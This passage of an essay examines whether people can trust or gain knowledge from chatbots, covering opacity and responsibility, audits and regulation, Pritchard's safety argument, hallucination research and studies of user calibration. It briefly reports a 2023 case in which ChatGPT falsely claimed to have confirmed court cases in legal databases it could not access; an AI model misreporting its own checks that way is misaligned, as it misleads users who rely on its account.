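Another approach is to keep responsibility with people and treat the AI system as a new kind of participant. The philosopher Ronald Giere argued that the Hubble Space Telescope, its computers and its staff produce knowledge together, but only the staff are agents who deserve praise or blame. His account works for a telescope because someone is responsible for understanding each instrument. If a classifier is essentially opaque, nobody has that understanding. Koskinen says the classifier then becomes a "quasi-agent", whose results scientists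 accept as they would a colleague's, although it cannot be responsible for them. She thinks this label describes the problem without solving it.

A third proposal is to treat a scientist and her AI system as one extended agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if she can notice and respond when something goes wrong. She would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster but might miss a subtler mistake, so Koskinen concludes that the condition isn't met.

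Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor, because people don't monitor their own memories this way either. Koskinen replies that Clark himself expects people to take care when they first learn to use a tool, but with an opaque system, neither the user nor anyone she trusts ever fully understands it. Koskinen also argues that Clark's theory requires people to accept information from the tool more or less automatically, which computer scientists don't do with AI output.

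Her strongest reply is that if an AI system's output is itself the evidence for a scientific claim, there may be no independent justification to examine. A chemist who thinks of a molecule's structure in a dream, by contrast, still has to support it with evidence that others can examine, and once she does, it doesn't matter how she came up with the idea.

This also limits her argument. In a footnote she agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI only to come up with hypotheses, which they then justify separately. If a chatbot directs a historian to a forgotten letter, its opacity does no harm as long as the historian reads the letter. Duede argues elsewhere that the justification for believing an AI system is reliable cannot be reduced to the justification for believing in instruments or experts. If he is right, scientists may need a new account of why they can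 rely on AI.

### Whether tests and audits could answer her

People sometimes take responsibility for a process they don't understand. An airport may use a sniffer dog even though the handler cannot explain how the dog recognises explosives. The handler and those who certify the dog can still take responsibility for training it, testing it with hidden samples, and withdrawing it if it misses too many. Outside testers could take similar responsibility for an AI system. They could report how often a classifier mislabels cells, under which conditions, and which errors are more common.

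Audits would give scientists someone to trust again. An auditor can be honest or negligent, and scientists can blame an auditor who signs a report without doing the tests. Koskinen already accepts that scientists depend on people who check other people's work, so audits fit her account of science better than reliability scores alone.

However, the auditor vouches only for how the system performed in her tests. Testers discovered the toaster patch because they were looking for ways to fool classifiers. Until then, a classifier with the same weakness could have passed every ordinary test. An auditor can take informed responsibility for results on photographs like those she tested, but not for every photograph a scientist might use. Koskinen wants someone to take full responsibility, which an auditor can't do. That standard may be higher than scientists need for a routine task with good test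 data, but it looks more reasonable where a mistake would be serious and nobody could check the result another way.

Another option is to hold people liable for mistakes whether or not they understood the system. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who delegate work to AI built into their own minds or bodies are no less responsible for mistakes in what they publish, and may share that responsibility with the designers. If the same holds for ordinary AI tools, everyone involved has a reason to be careful. But people can accept blame for an error they could not have foreseen, so liability does not give them the understanding that Koskinen thinks is missing.

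### What laws and promises tell a user about one answer

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots), evaluate the models, and fine providers that break the rules. A user can therefore infer that a provider has something to lose if it misleads the regulator, but very little about whether a chatbot has just given her the right dose of a medicine, because the Commission does not check individual answers. Caltagirone and colleagues also quote Johann Laux and colleagues, who say that the Act's emphasis on trustworthiness is partly strategic, since people who trust AI will use it more. Official talk of trustworthy AI is therefore not independent evidence that a product deserves trust.

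Illinois now has a law on AI audits. An audit can be better evidence than a company's own word, but its value depends on what the auditors examined. If they checked whether a developer followed its safety plan, a clean report is a reason to think the company keeps its commitments. It supports a particular medical answer only if the auditors also tested that version of the system on similar medical questions. A lift certificate supports confidence in the next ride because rides are much alike, but questions to a chatbot vary far more.

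Voluntary commitments are weaker. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a legally unenforceable accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. A user can infer that these companies would be embarrassed if outsiders caught them breaking their word. But she learns nothing about the particular answer she received until the evaluators publish results for questions like hers.

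Doctors, lawyers and accountants have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their clients' best interests. Schneier proposes a similar duty for those who handle people's data, including in AI assistants. If that duty covered recommendations, a traveller could reasonably assume that no hotel had paid for its place in the answer, and she could sue the company behind the assistant if one had. The hotel might still be bad, because a duty of loyalty doesn't make the advice accurate.

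## Whether a mostly accurate source can give knowledge

Suppose a chatbot answers 99 out of 100 factual questions correctly. A defender of thin trust would probably say that people can rely on it and learn from it, provided its record covers the kind of question they ask. Pritchard disagrees, although he accepts that generative AI is usually right. He thinks a source deserves even thin trust, the kind people place in a parachute, only if it could not easily fail them.

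Pritchard argues that relying on a source is appropriate only if its answers are safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false, and that knowledge requires safety too. Generative AI sometimes hallucinates, presenting invented statements as facts, and he takes this to show that it could easily give a false answer in place of a true one. He concludes that nobody should trust it as a source of information, and that someone who believes a true answer only because a chatbot gave it does not know that it is true.

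### Safety and reliability

Pritchard uses "reliability" to mean a probability, the share of a source's answers that are true. Safety depends on how much would have had to change for things to go wrong. A thrill-seeker dangling from the side of a penthouse may well survive, but he is not safe, because he would die if his grip slipped. He would be safe watching television inside the same apartment, where a fatal fall could not easily happen.

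Philosophers usually explain this with possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. A world is close if it differs only a little from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out three versions. Timothy Williamson holds that a person who knows something avoids error in every close case. Ernest Sosa requires that if she believed the claim, it would be true. Pritchard's version is slightly more lenient. It requires her belief to stay true in all the very close worlds where she forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

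Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock shows why they want such a condition. A woman looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it. She still does not know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later.

A stopped clock is also unreliable, so this case does not separate safety from reliability. Pritchard can only separate the two with an example of something that usually works but could still easily fail.

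### A parachute and a lottery ticket

Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. In a companion paper, *AI and Bullshit* (2026), he locates the flaw in one weak part. He thinks nobody should trust this parachute, however favourable the odds. He also says that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without a parachute, not because the main one is unreliable.

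Probability alone can explain more simply why people would refuse this parachute and want a reserve. A 1 per cent chance of death is enormous, and over 100 jumps the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent. A reserve that was no better but failed independently would cut the risk on each jump from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

A fairer test compares two parachutes that are equally likely to fail. One has the weak part, and the other comes from a batch of 100 in which 99 are perfect and one is sewn shut, with no way to tell them apart. A jumper has no obvious reason to prefer either. If she picks a perfect one from the batch, whether she was safe depends on whether we judge the parachute she wore or the way she chose it.

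Pritchard makes the same point with an alarm clock that works 99 per cent of the time and otherwise fails for no apparent reason. Someone with an important interview should not depend on it, but she could reasonably use it on an ordinary Saturday. This suggests that the acceptable risk depends on what she would lose by oversleeping.

Pritchard gives the example of a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner. A woman concludes from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. The chance that she is wrong is one in ten million, but most people would say that she doesn't know it has lost until she sees the result. Pritchard explains that she could easily have been wrong, since only a few balls had to fall differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the paper takes great care to print it correctly.

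This comparison is not quite fair either, because the newspaper makes the reader's belief more likely to be true as well as safer. If the paper misprints the winning number once in 100,000 draws, she will wrongly conclude that she lost only if her ticket won and the paper made a mistake. The chance of that is 1 in a trillion. The football page is a better comparison. If the paper prints the wrong score once in 10,000 matches, a reader is 1,000 times more likely to be wrong about the score than a ticket holder who relies on the odds alone is about her ticket. Most people would still say that the football fan knows the score and the ticket holder doesn't know that she lost.

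So a high probability of being right is not enough for knowledge, as Pritchard claims. The lottery example is weaker evidence that such a probability is not enough for reliance. The ticket holder can sensibly plan her spending on the assumption that she has lost. Pritchard says anyone would be appalled if a friend tore up their ticket because of the long odds, but keeping the ticket has no downside, so tearing it up would be silly whatever the friend knew.

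### Which errors could easily happen

To apply this to a chatbot, we need to say which false answers it nearly gave. Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so a tester can ask the same question in 1,000 new conversations and count the mistakes. Suppose 990 answers are right and 10 are wrong. Did a user who got a right answer nearly form a false belief?

She did by the standard of the lottery, since a different random number could have given her a wrong answer. But by that standard, a source that gave one wrong answer in a million would also be unsafe, and no test could show that a chatbot was safe. Even 1,000 correct answers in a row to the same question would make the tester only about 95 per cent confident that the error rate on that question was below 3 in 1,000.

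A tester could instead count an error as close only if it occurs more than once in 10,000 attempts. This turns safety into a kind of probability, and the ticket holder's belief would then count as safe.

Developers can also turn off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. It would then normally give the same answer to the same question every time, so a correct answer would look perfectly safe. But this setting adds no information to the model, and a small change in the question's wording might still produce a false answer. A sensible test would therefore vary the wording too.

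Repeated sampling can still reveal how a model's errors are spread across questions, which an average hides. Imagine two models that each answer the same 1,000 questions many times. One gets each question right 99 per cent of the time. The other always gets 980 of them right and gets the remaining 20 right half the time. Both are 99 per cent accurate overall, but any of the first model's answers might have been wrong, while most of the second model's were never at risk of being wrong. This supports Pritchard's claim that reliability does not determine safety. It also means that a hallucination in answer to one question does not show that the answer to another was unsafe.

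Williamson doubts that safety can be used as a test for knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we cannot decide which cases are similar enough to matter without already drawing on our views about who knows what. If he is right, safety cannot settle an argument about whether chatbots give knowledge. People who already think a user can learn from a chatbot that Canberra is the capital of Australia will regard its inventions about obscure poets as too different to matter, and their opponents will not. Pritchard intends his version of safety to avoid this circularity.

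Zhao and Baumann (2020) argue in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* that safety theorists struggle to deny that people know their lottery tickets have lost without also denying them a lot of ordinary knowledge, and that Pritchard's own solution fails. In one of Sosa's examples, a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute in a tower block and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The bag could snag on the way down, and that would take little more change in events than a few lottery balls falling differently. If such a possibility is close enough to rule out knowledge, people know very little about what will happen next. If it isn't, Pritchard needs to explain why a rare hallucination is any closer.

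### How finely to describe the source

Safety theorists ask whether a belief could easily have been false if the person had formed it in the same way. Someone who looks out of the window and sees that it is raining knows that it is raining, even if she could easily have believed a false weather report instead. *John Hawthorne maps out Williamsonian safety conditions in epistemology*, a summary on the philosophy website 3:16 AM, describes safety as a family of views that differ over which possibilities count as nearby and what counts as the same method. *Saving safety from counterexamples* defends a version that depends on the method as the most plausible.

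With a chatbot, the method might be "asking a chatbot", "asking this model about geography" or "asking this model for the capital of a large country". The choice matters because chatbots make more errors on some questions than on others. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, notes that the training text agrees so widely about the capital of France that "Paris" is the most probable next word. But in October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about John Major, a former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) notes that earlier research found models fabricating answers near the limits of their knowledge.

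If the method is asking the model for well-documented facts, its answer about Paris may be safe even if it invents answers about ponds. Pritchard's conclusion would then be false for a large class of everyday questions. He does not divide questions this way. He argues from the fact that generative AI hallucinates to a conclusion about generative AI as a source.

He might object that narrow descriptions make safety too easy to achieve, and he would be partly right. Someone who guesses that 17 times 24 is 408 is lucky to be right, even though her belief is a truth of arithmetic and could not have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard would handle such cases by also counting false beliefs she could easily have formed in the same way, such as that the answer is 418. So the method has to cover more than one answer.

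But a source does not have to be accurate about everything to give knowledge. *Against global method safety* (Bernecker, 2020) criticises the view that a person knows something only if her method would also give her true beliefs about relevantly similar claims in all nearby worlds. He thinks this rules out too much. Even this demanding view requires accuracy only about *relevantly similar* claims, and it is not obvious that an invented story about a politician is relevantly similar to a claim about the capital of France.

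Another possible objection is that the user's own method is what counts, and that someone who believes everything a chatbot tells her uses the same method for Paris and for the pond. But a short-sighted hiker who believes her eyes at any distance can know that there is a sheep two metres away, even though she would mistake a distant boulder for a sheep. This suggests that a careless user can likewise know that Paris is the capital of France. Distant things look blurred, however, whereas an invented answer can be as fluent as a true one. This makes it harder for users to tell good answers from bad ones, but safety as Pritchard defines it does not require this ability.

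The description should probably also include what the system draws on. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that, without access to any tracking data, tells a customer her package will arrive on Tuesday. If another chatbot wrote the same sentence after reading the courier's tracking page, its answer would be much safer, although the customer might see no difference.

### Newspapers, experts and indifference to truth

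If any possible error made a source unsafe, nobody could learn from newspapers or experts, since both make mistakes. Pritchard therefore has to show that hallucinations are different, and he argues that the difference lies in where they come from. An expert who makes a mistake was trying to get it right, and a liar says what he believes is false, but a model that hallucinates does neither. As evidence, Pritchard points out that chatbots readily withdraw false statements, whereas a liar would be more likely to insist on them. He concludes that hallucinations reveal "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from a 2025 article by Johan Fredrikzon. In his view, a model gives true answers by default because it imitates experts, but it can easily give false ones because it is indifferent to truth.

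This is why some philosophers compare chatbots to bullshitters. In Harry Frankfurt's account, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. He may want to impress people or get out of an awkward situation. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in roughly this sense. Pritchard thinks this is not strictly correct, because a bullshitter has motives that matter more to him than the truth, while AI has no motives and so "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". But he thinks the comparison is apt in another way, because a bullshitter who mostly says true things could easily have said false ones, and so could a chatbot.

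The qualification makes it harder to explain hallucinations by indifference. If a model has no attitudes, it lacks concern for the truth only in the way a thermometer does, and a thermometer can be safe because the temperature controls its reading. Similarly, an expert's concern for truth makes her safer because it leads her to check things. A sincere but careless historian may be a less safe source than a cynical one whose publisher verifies every date.

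Two examples that Pritchard uses, the audited tax adviser and Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, support this. People can rely on both because something outside the informant keeps the results accurate. Whether people can rely on a chatbot therefore depends on how closely its answers follow the facts, not on whether it cares about them.

Pritchard offers a reason to think that language models' answers follow the facts loosely. Developers train models on what people have written about the world, so the answers reflect human judgements and not the world itself. But an encyclopaedia editor who has never been to Australia also works from other people's reports. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* describes language models as reliable transmitters of information that people have already reasoned out, although they pass on people's errors too. A model's answers may follow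 the facts quite closely where thousands of good sources agree, but they do so less closely where there is little information to pass on.

Checks can also improve safety without giving a model any concern for truth. For Fisher, a language model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and suitable safeguards could prevent this. She asked ChatGPT the question about John Major twice, and suspected that it had begun to check its answers in between. One prompt is weak evidence of that, and OpenAI may have changed something else. But if a system caught most of the answers it made up, it would be in much the same position as the audited adviser.

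It would also help if a model declined to answer when it had little basis for an answer. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the first invents answers to the remaining 100 and the second declines to answer them. As *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* points out, an ordinary accuracy test may give both the same score. A user who believed every answer would acquire 100 false beliefs from the first model and none from the second. Pritchard's contrast with experts is strongest here, since good experts often admit when a question is outside their field.

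### What reliabilists can answer

Goldman's process reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, and a justified belief can fall short of knowledge. A reliabilist could therefore agree with Pritchard that a user doesn't strictly know what the chatbot told her, but hold that she is justified in believing it.

They disagree more directly about reliance, and here Pritchard's position is weaker. One of his own examples of trust in objects is a golfer who trusts the weather app on her phone. Forecasts can easily be wrong, but if the app has a good record, she isn't unreasonable to leave her umbrella at home. Pritchard could answer that she should trust the app only about the chance of rain, which it may safely get right. A chatbot could earn the same limited trust by giving well-founded probabilities, but it usually states that something is so.

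Reliabilists can also measure reliability in a way that accounts for fragility. A parachute with a weak part might open on 99 out of 100 calm days but fail much more often in the cold or after heavy use. If engineers tested it in all the conditions that skydivers meet, its measured reliability would fall. This fits Durán's idea that reliability is a standing tendency, for which a track record is only evidence. Pritchard is sceptical of Orestis Palermos's argument that reliability can imply safety if it is not read purely as a statistic, but he sets the issue aside because he is discussing only the statistical reading. Pritchard's own argument therefore addresses a simpler view than Durán's.

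Other recent work approaches the question differently from Pritchard's August 2026 paper. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) examines cases in which a language model does the right thing but explains it wrongly. The paper treats these as luck, borrowing Sosa's distinction between a performance that is merely accurate and one that is "apt", meaning that it succeeds through competence. This conclusion seems hasty, because a cyclist can balance competently without knowing how she does it.

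*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis, argues that a language model can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary informant, so a belief that rests only on its output is unjustified. DuVall tests this against several theories of testimony. Some require a hearer to have positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, such as a friend's history of being right about road closures. Others allow a hearer to believe a neighbour she has never met, as long as she has no reason for doubt.

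Another master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026), suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human informants, without claiming that they are. We could then compare an AI system to a very well-read stranger who is nearly always right but occasionally makes up a book. Most people would probably believe him about the capital of France, but would look up any book he recommended before citing it. This fits the narrower descriptions of the method better than it fits a single verdict on everything he says.

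### Knowledge with independent support

Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than the title of his paper suggests. He argues that people cannot gain knowledge by trusting generative AI alone, but he does not deny that they can gain it by using generative AI. A user who is alert to hallucinations and checks what she reads can form safe beliefs.

He does not say exactly what counts as independent support. If evidence of a chatbot's good record were enough, a reliabilist could accept his conclusion and change little. But the lottery case suggests that it isn't enough, because the ticket holder very probably lost and still doesn't know that she did. She needs evidence that would have been different if she had won, such as the printed result. Likewise, a chatbot user needs support that would probably have revealed the error if this particular answer had been false.

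Suppose a chatbot is wrong about 1 question in 100, and a user looks up every answer in a source that would reveal 95 per cent of the chatbot's mistakes. She will then accept a false answer about once in 2,000 questions. Pritchard would add that she is also safer, because a single mistake by the chatbot is no longer enough to mislead her. But a check is little help if it is prone to the same mistakes. A second chatbot, for example, may repeat the first one's mistake if both learned it from the same text.

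Background knowledge can presumably help people catch some errors. A pharmacist who reads that a child should take ten times the normal dose will notice the mistake without looking anything up. Developers could also build checks into the product. Pritchard accepts that AI could deserve the trust people place in objects if developers solved the problems that make it unsafe.

Pritchard's conclusion most affects people who ask about something obscure, know little about it and cannot check the answer. A woman who asks a chatbot about the side effects of a rare medicine, perhaps because she has nobody else to ask, may be in this position. If the answer is true but she believes it only because the chatbot gave it, she does not have knowledge by his standard.

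## Whether users can tell false answers from true ones

Thin trust can be selective. A reader can believe a newspaper's football scores without believing its horoscopes. A chatbot user could likewise accept some answers and reject others, but only if false answers look different from true ones or she knows roughly where to expect them. The woman who asked about a rare medicine doesn't know where to expect errors, and she can't spot invented side effects if the chatbot describes them as fluently as real ones.

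### How people judge an unfamiliar source

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus describes five ways people decide whether to believe a claim they read online, and argues that none of them works well for a chatbot's claims.

One way to judge a claim is by authority, which means believing it because it comes from an established source. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only what people write, not the world they write about. He imagines a language model trained on everything people have written about chess, including gossip. It might play well for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer instead of moving. Kenneth Li and colleagues, however, found a representation of the board inside a language model they had trained on the game Othello. Magnus replies that they trained it only on games, whereas a chatbot's answer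 may also draw on what people have written about Shakespeare's play. This explains why a chatbot might play Othello badly, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no model of the board.

Style is another clue. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to pick up the knowledge while they learn the vocabulary. This doesn't hold for language models, which can write like experts whether or not what they write is true.

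People also ask whether a claim is plausible, which helps them reject false ones. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Readers can see that two of those names must be wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Plausibility is less useful for deciding which claims to accept. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, listeners can often believe it, partly because people tend to signal when they are only guessing. Magnus thinks a chatbot gives no such signals, because it cannot distinguish a conjecture from an assertion.

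Someone who already knows part of a subject can test a source on that part and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, a word that has a different meaning in statistics. It works with ordinary sources because their knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT could answer Magnus well on inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and badly on the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that goes by that name in only a handful of papers. Testing it first made things worse. ChatGPT replied that it had no information when he asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, but if he asked about inductive risk first, it wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible.

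In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could spot any mistake. Anyone can test a model on their own life in the same way, but a model that gets one person's career right may still get another person's wrong. A wrong answer is more informative, because a model that invents a degree for someone will probably invent other things too.

The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, adds little. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given him were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. A judge later fined him and a colleague. Magnus also wonders why a user who consults traditional sources as well needs the chatbot. One answer is that a claim can be much easier to check than to find.

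Magnus tried his examples on an early version of ChatGPT, and newer models may well do better on them. He is also probably too pessimistic about asking twice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these dates would have seemed believable, but a user who asked again would have known that something was wrong. Asking the original question again in a new conversation would have been more useful to the lawyer than asking the chatbot to confirm its answer, as he did.

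### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such invented dates partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays, unlike spelling and grammar, don't follow patterns, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays at this stage, even if every statement in the text is true. They use the share of facts that appear once to estimate how much the text left out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

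Their more general proof compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose someone uses a model to sort a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. She counts a statement as valid if the model would write it with a probability above a fixed threshold. If this sorts a fraction m of the statements wrongly, then the share of errors in what the model itself writes is at least

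2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could write, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small at this stage. A model with no information about someone's birthday sorts right dates from wrong ones about as well as a coin toss, so m is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny and the bound is close to 1. Unless the model has learned to say "I don't know", nearly every such date it gives will be wrong.

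A finished product could still avoid hallucinating by answering from a fixed list of facts and saying "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, also argues that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, though no model will ever answer everything correctly because some questions are unanswerable.

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove false answers, but the tests they use to compare models reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit.

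A penalty for mistakes changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For example, if t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. If it is 80 per cent likely to be right, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under the usual scoring, it would average 0.6 and 0.8 points, so it should answer in both cases.

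The user sees the answer but not the probability behind it. A guess may also be very specific, such as "30 September" rather than the safer "some time in autumn", and people normally take such detail as a sign of knowledge.

The argument shows that tests reward guessing, but it does not show how much hallucination this causes. Some errors probably have another source. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They attribute this partly to the way language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter. Searching the web reduces hallucinations but does not remove the incentive to guess, because a model whose search finds nothing still scores better by guessing.

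### How often recent models are wrong

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models released in 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. They also tried a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. The shares of wrong and declined answers below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

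| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Claude declined to answer a third of the questions, which spared its users many false answers. But about 45 per cent of the answers it did give were wrong, only slightly below GPT-5's 47 per cent. A model that often declines to answer can therefore still be wrong much of the time when it does answer.

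The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, so asking again helps more than Magnus thought. Agreement is still weak evidence on hard questions, since about a quarter of the answers GPT-5 gave after the check were wrong. The check also removed some right answers for every model, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy scores has a reason to leave it out.

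Kalai and colleagues then told the models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models were still overconfident without the check. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Some models from 2026 have similar problems. The website Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86 per cent of the time, so about 37 per cent of its responses were wrong. In the same situation, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave a wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 36 per cent of the time. Developers have since released newer models.

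Both tests are much harder than most of what people ask. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports figures from an OpenAI system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI system with web access marked the responses. About 0.8 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, but 5.8 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response usually makes several claims. If each has a 0.8 per cent chance of being false, a response with seven or eight claims will contain a false one about 6 per cent of the time.

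These are a developer's own figures, and the AI marker may have missed errors. A newer version is also not always more accurate, since the rate of incorrect claims rose from 1.1 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking before it fell. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

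Depending on the test, a recent model may get fewer than 1 in 100 claims wrong or nearly half its answers wrong. This supports Magnus's doubt that a single error rate means much. He points out that the rate depends on the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question. A developer may also correct an answer that attracted bad publicity without making the chatbot more accurate in general.

News is a particular problem because the right answers keep changing. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published an audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, counting faults such as poor sourcing and missing context as well as inaccuracy.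 Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the audit. But journalists are well placed to notice that an answer is six months out of date, which a casual reader could easily miss.

### How well users' confidence matches accuracy

Users could cope with these error rates if they felt less sure of the answers that were more likely to be wrong. Users, like models, can be well or badly calibrated. If a user is perfectly calibrated, 70 per cent of the answers she gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right.

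Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and conf and acc are the group's average confidence and accuracy. Suppose a user gives each of 60 answers a 90 per cent chance of being right and each of another 40 a 50 per cent chance. If 70 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second are right, her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

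Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this measure to compare users with the models. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being right, which users normally don't see. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in an answer and the model's, and Steyvers and colleagues measured it by comparing users' calibration error with the model's.

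The study's 301 participants, recruited in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, which had 122 of the participants, the models explained their answers in their usual way.

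| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: users | Telling right from wrong: model | Telling right from wrong: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The last two columns give the probability that users had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, so users did only slightly better than chance. They did no better with GPT-4o, although their calibration error was much lower. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. If 63 per cent of answers are right, a user who gives every answer a 63 per cent chance of being right has no calibration error but can't tell which ones to reject.

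The experiment probably made users look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o was right on 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. A user who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have been too confident. That could explain part of the calibration error, but not why users had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

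Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50 per cent were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it than those who rated it lower. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. Most participants were not experts, though, and a pharmacist judging an answer about doses would presumably do better.

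In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and for some questions each participant saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Across the three models, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the sentence. This is consistent with Magnus's point about style.

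Expressions of doubt were more useful. Participants were less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure". When the wording matched the model's own confidence, participants' calibration error fell for all three models, and their score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

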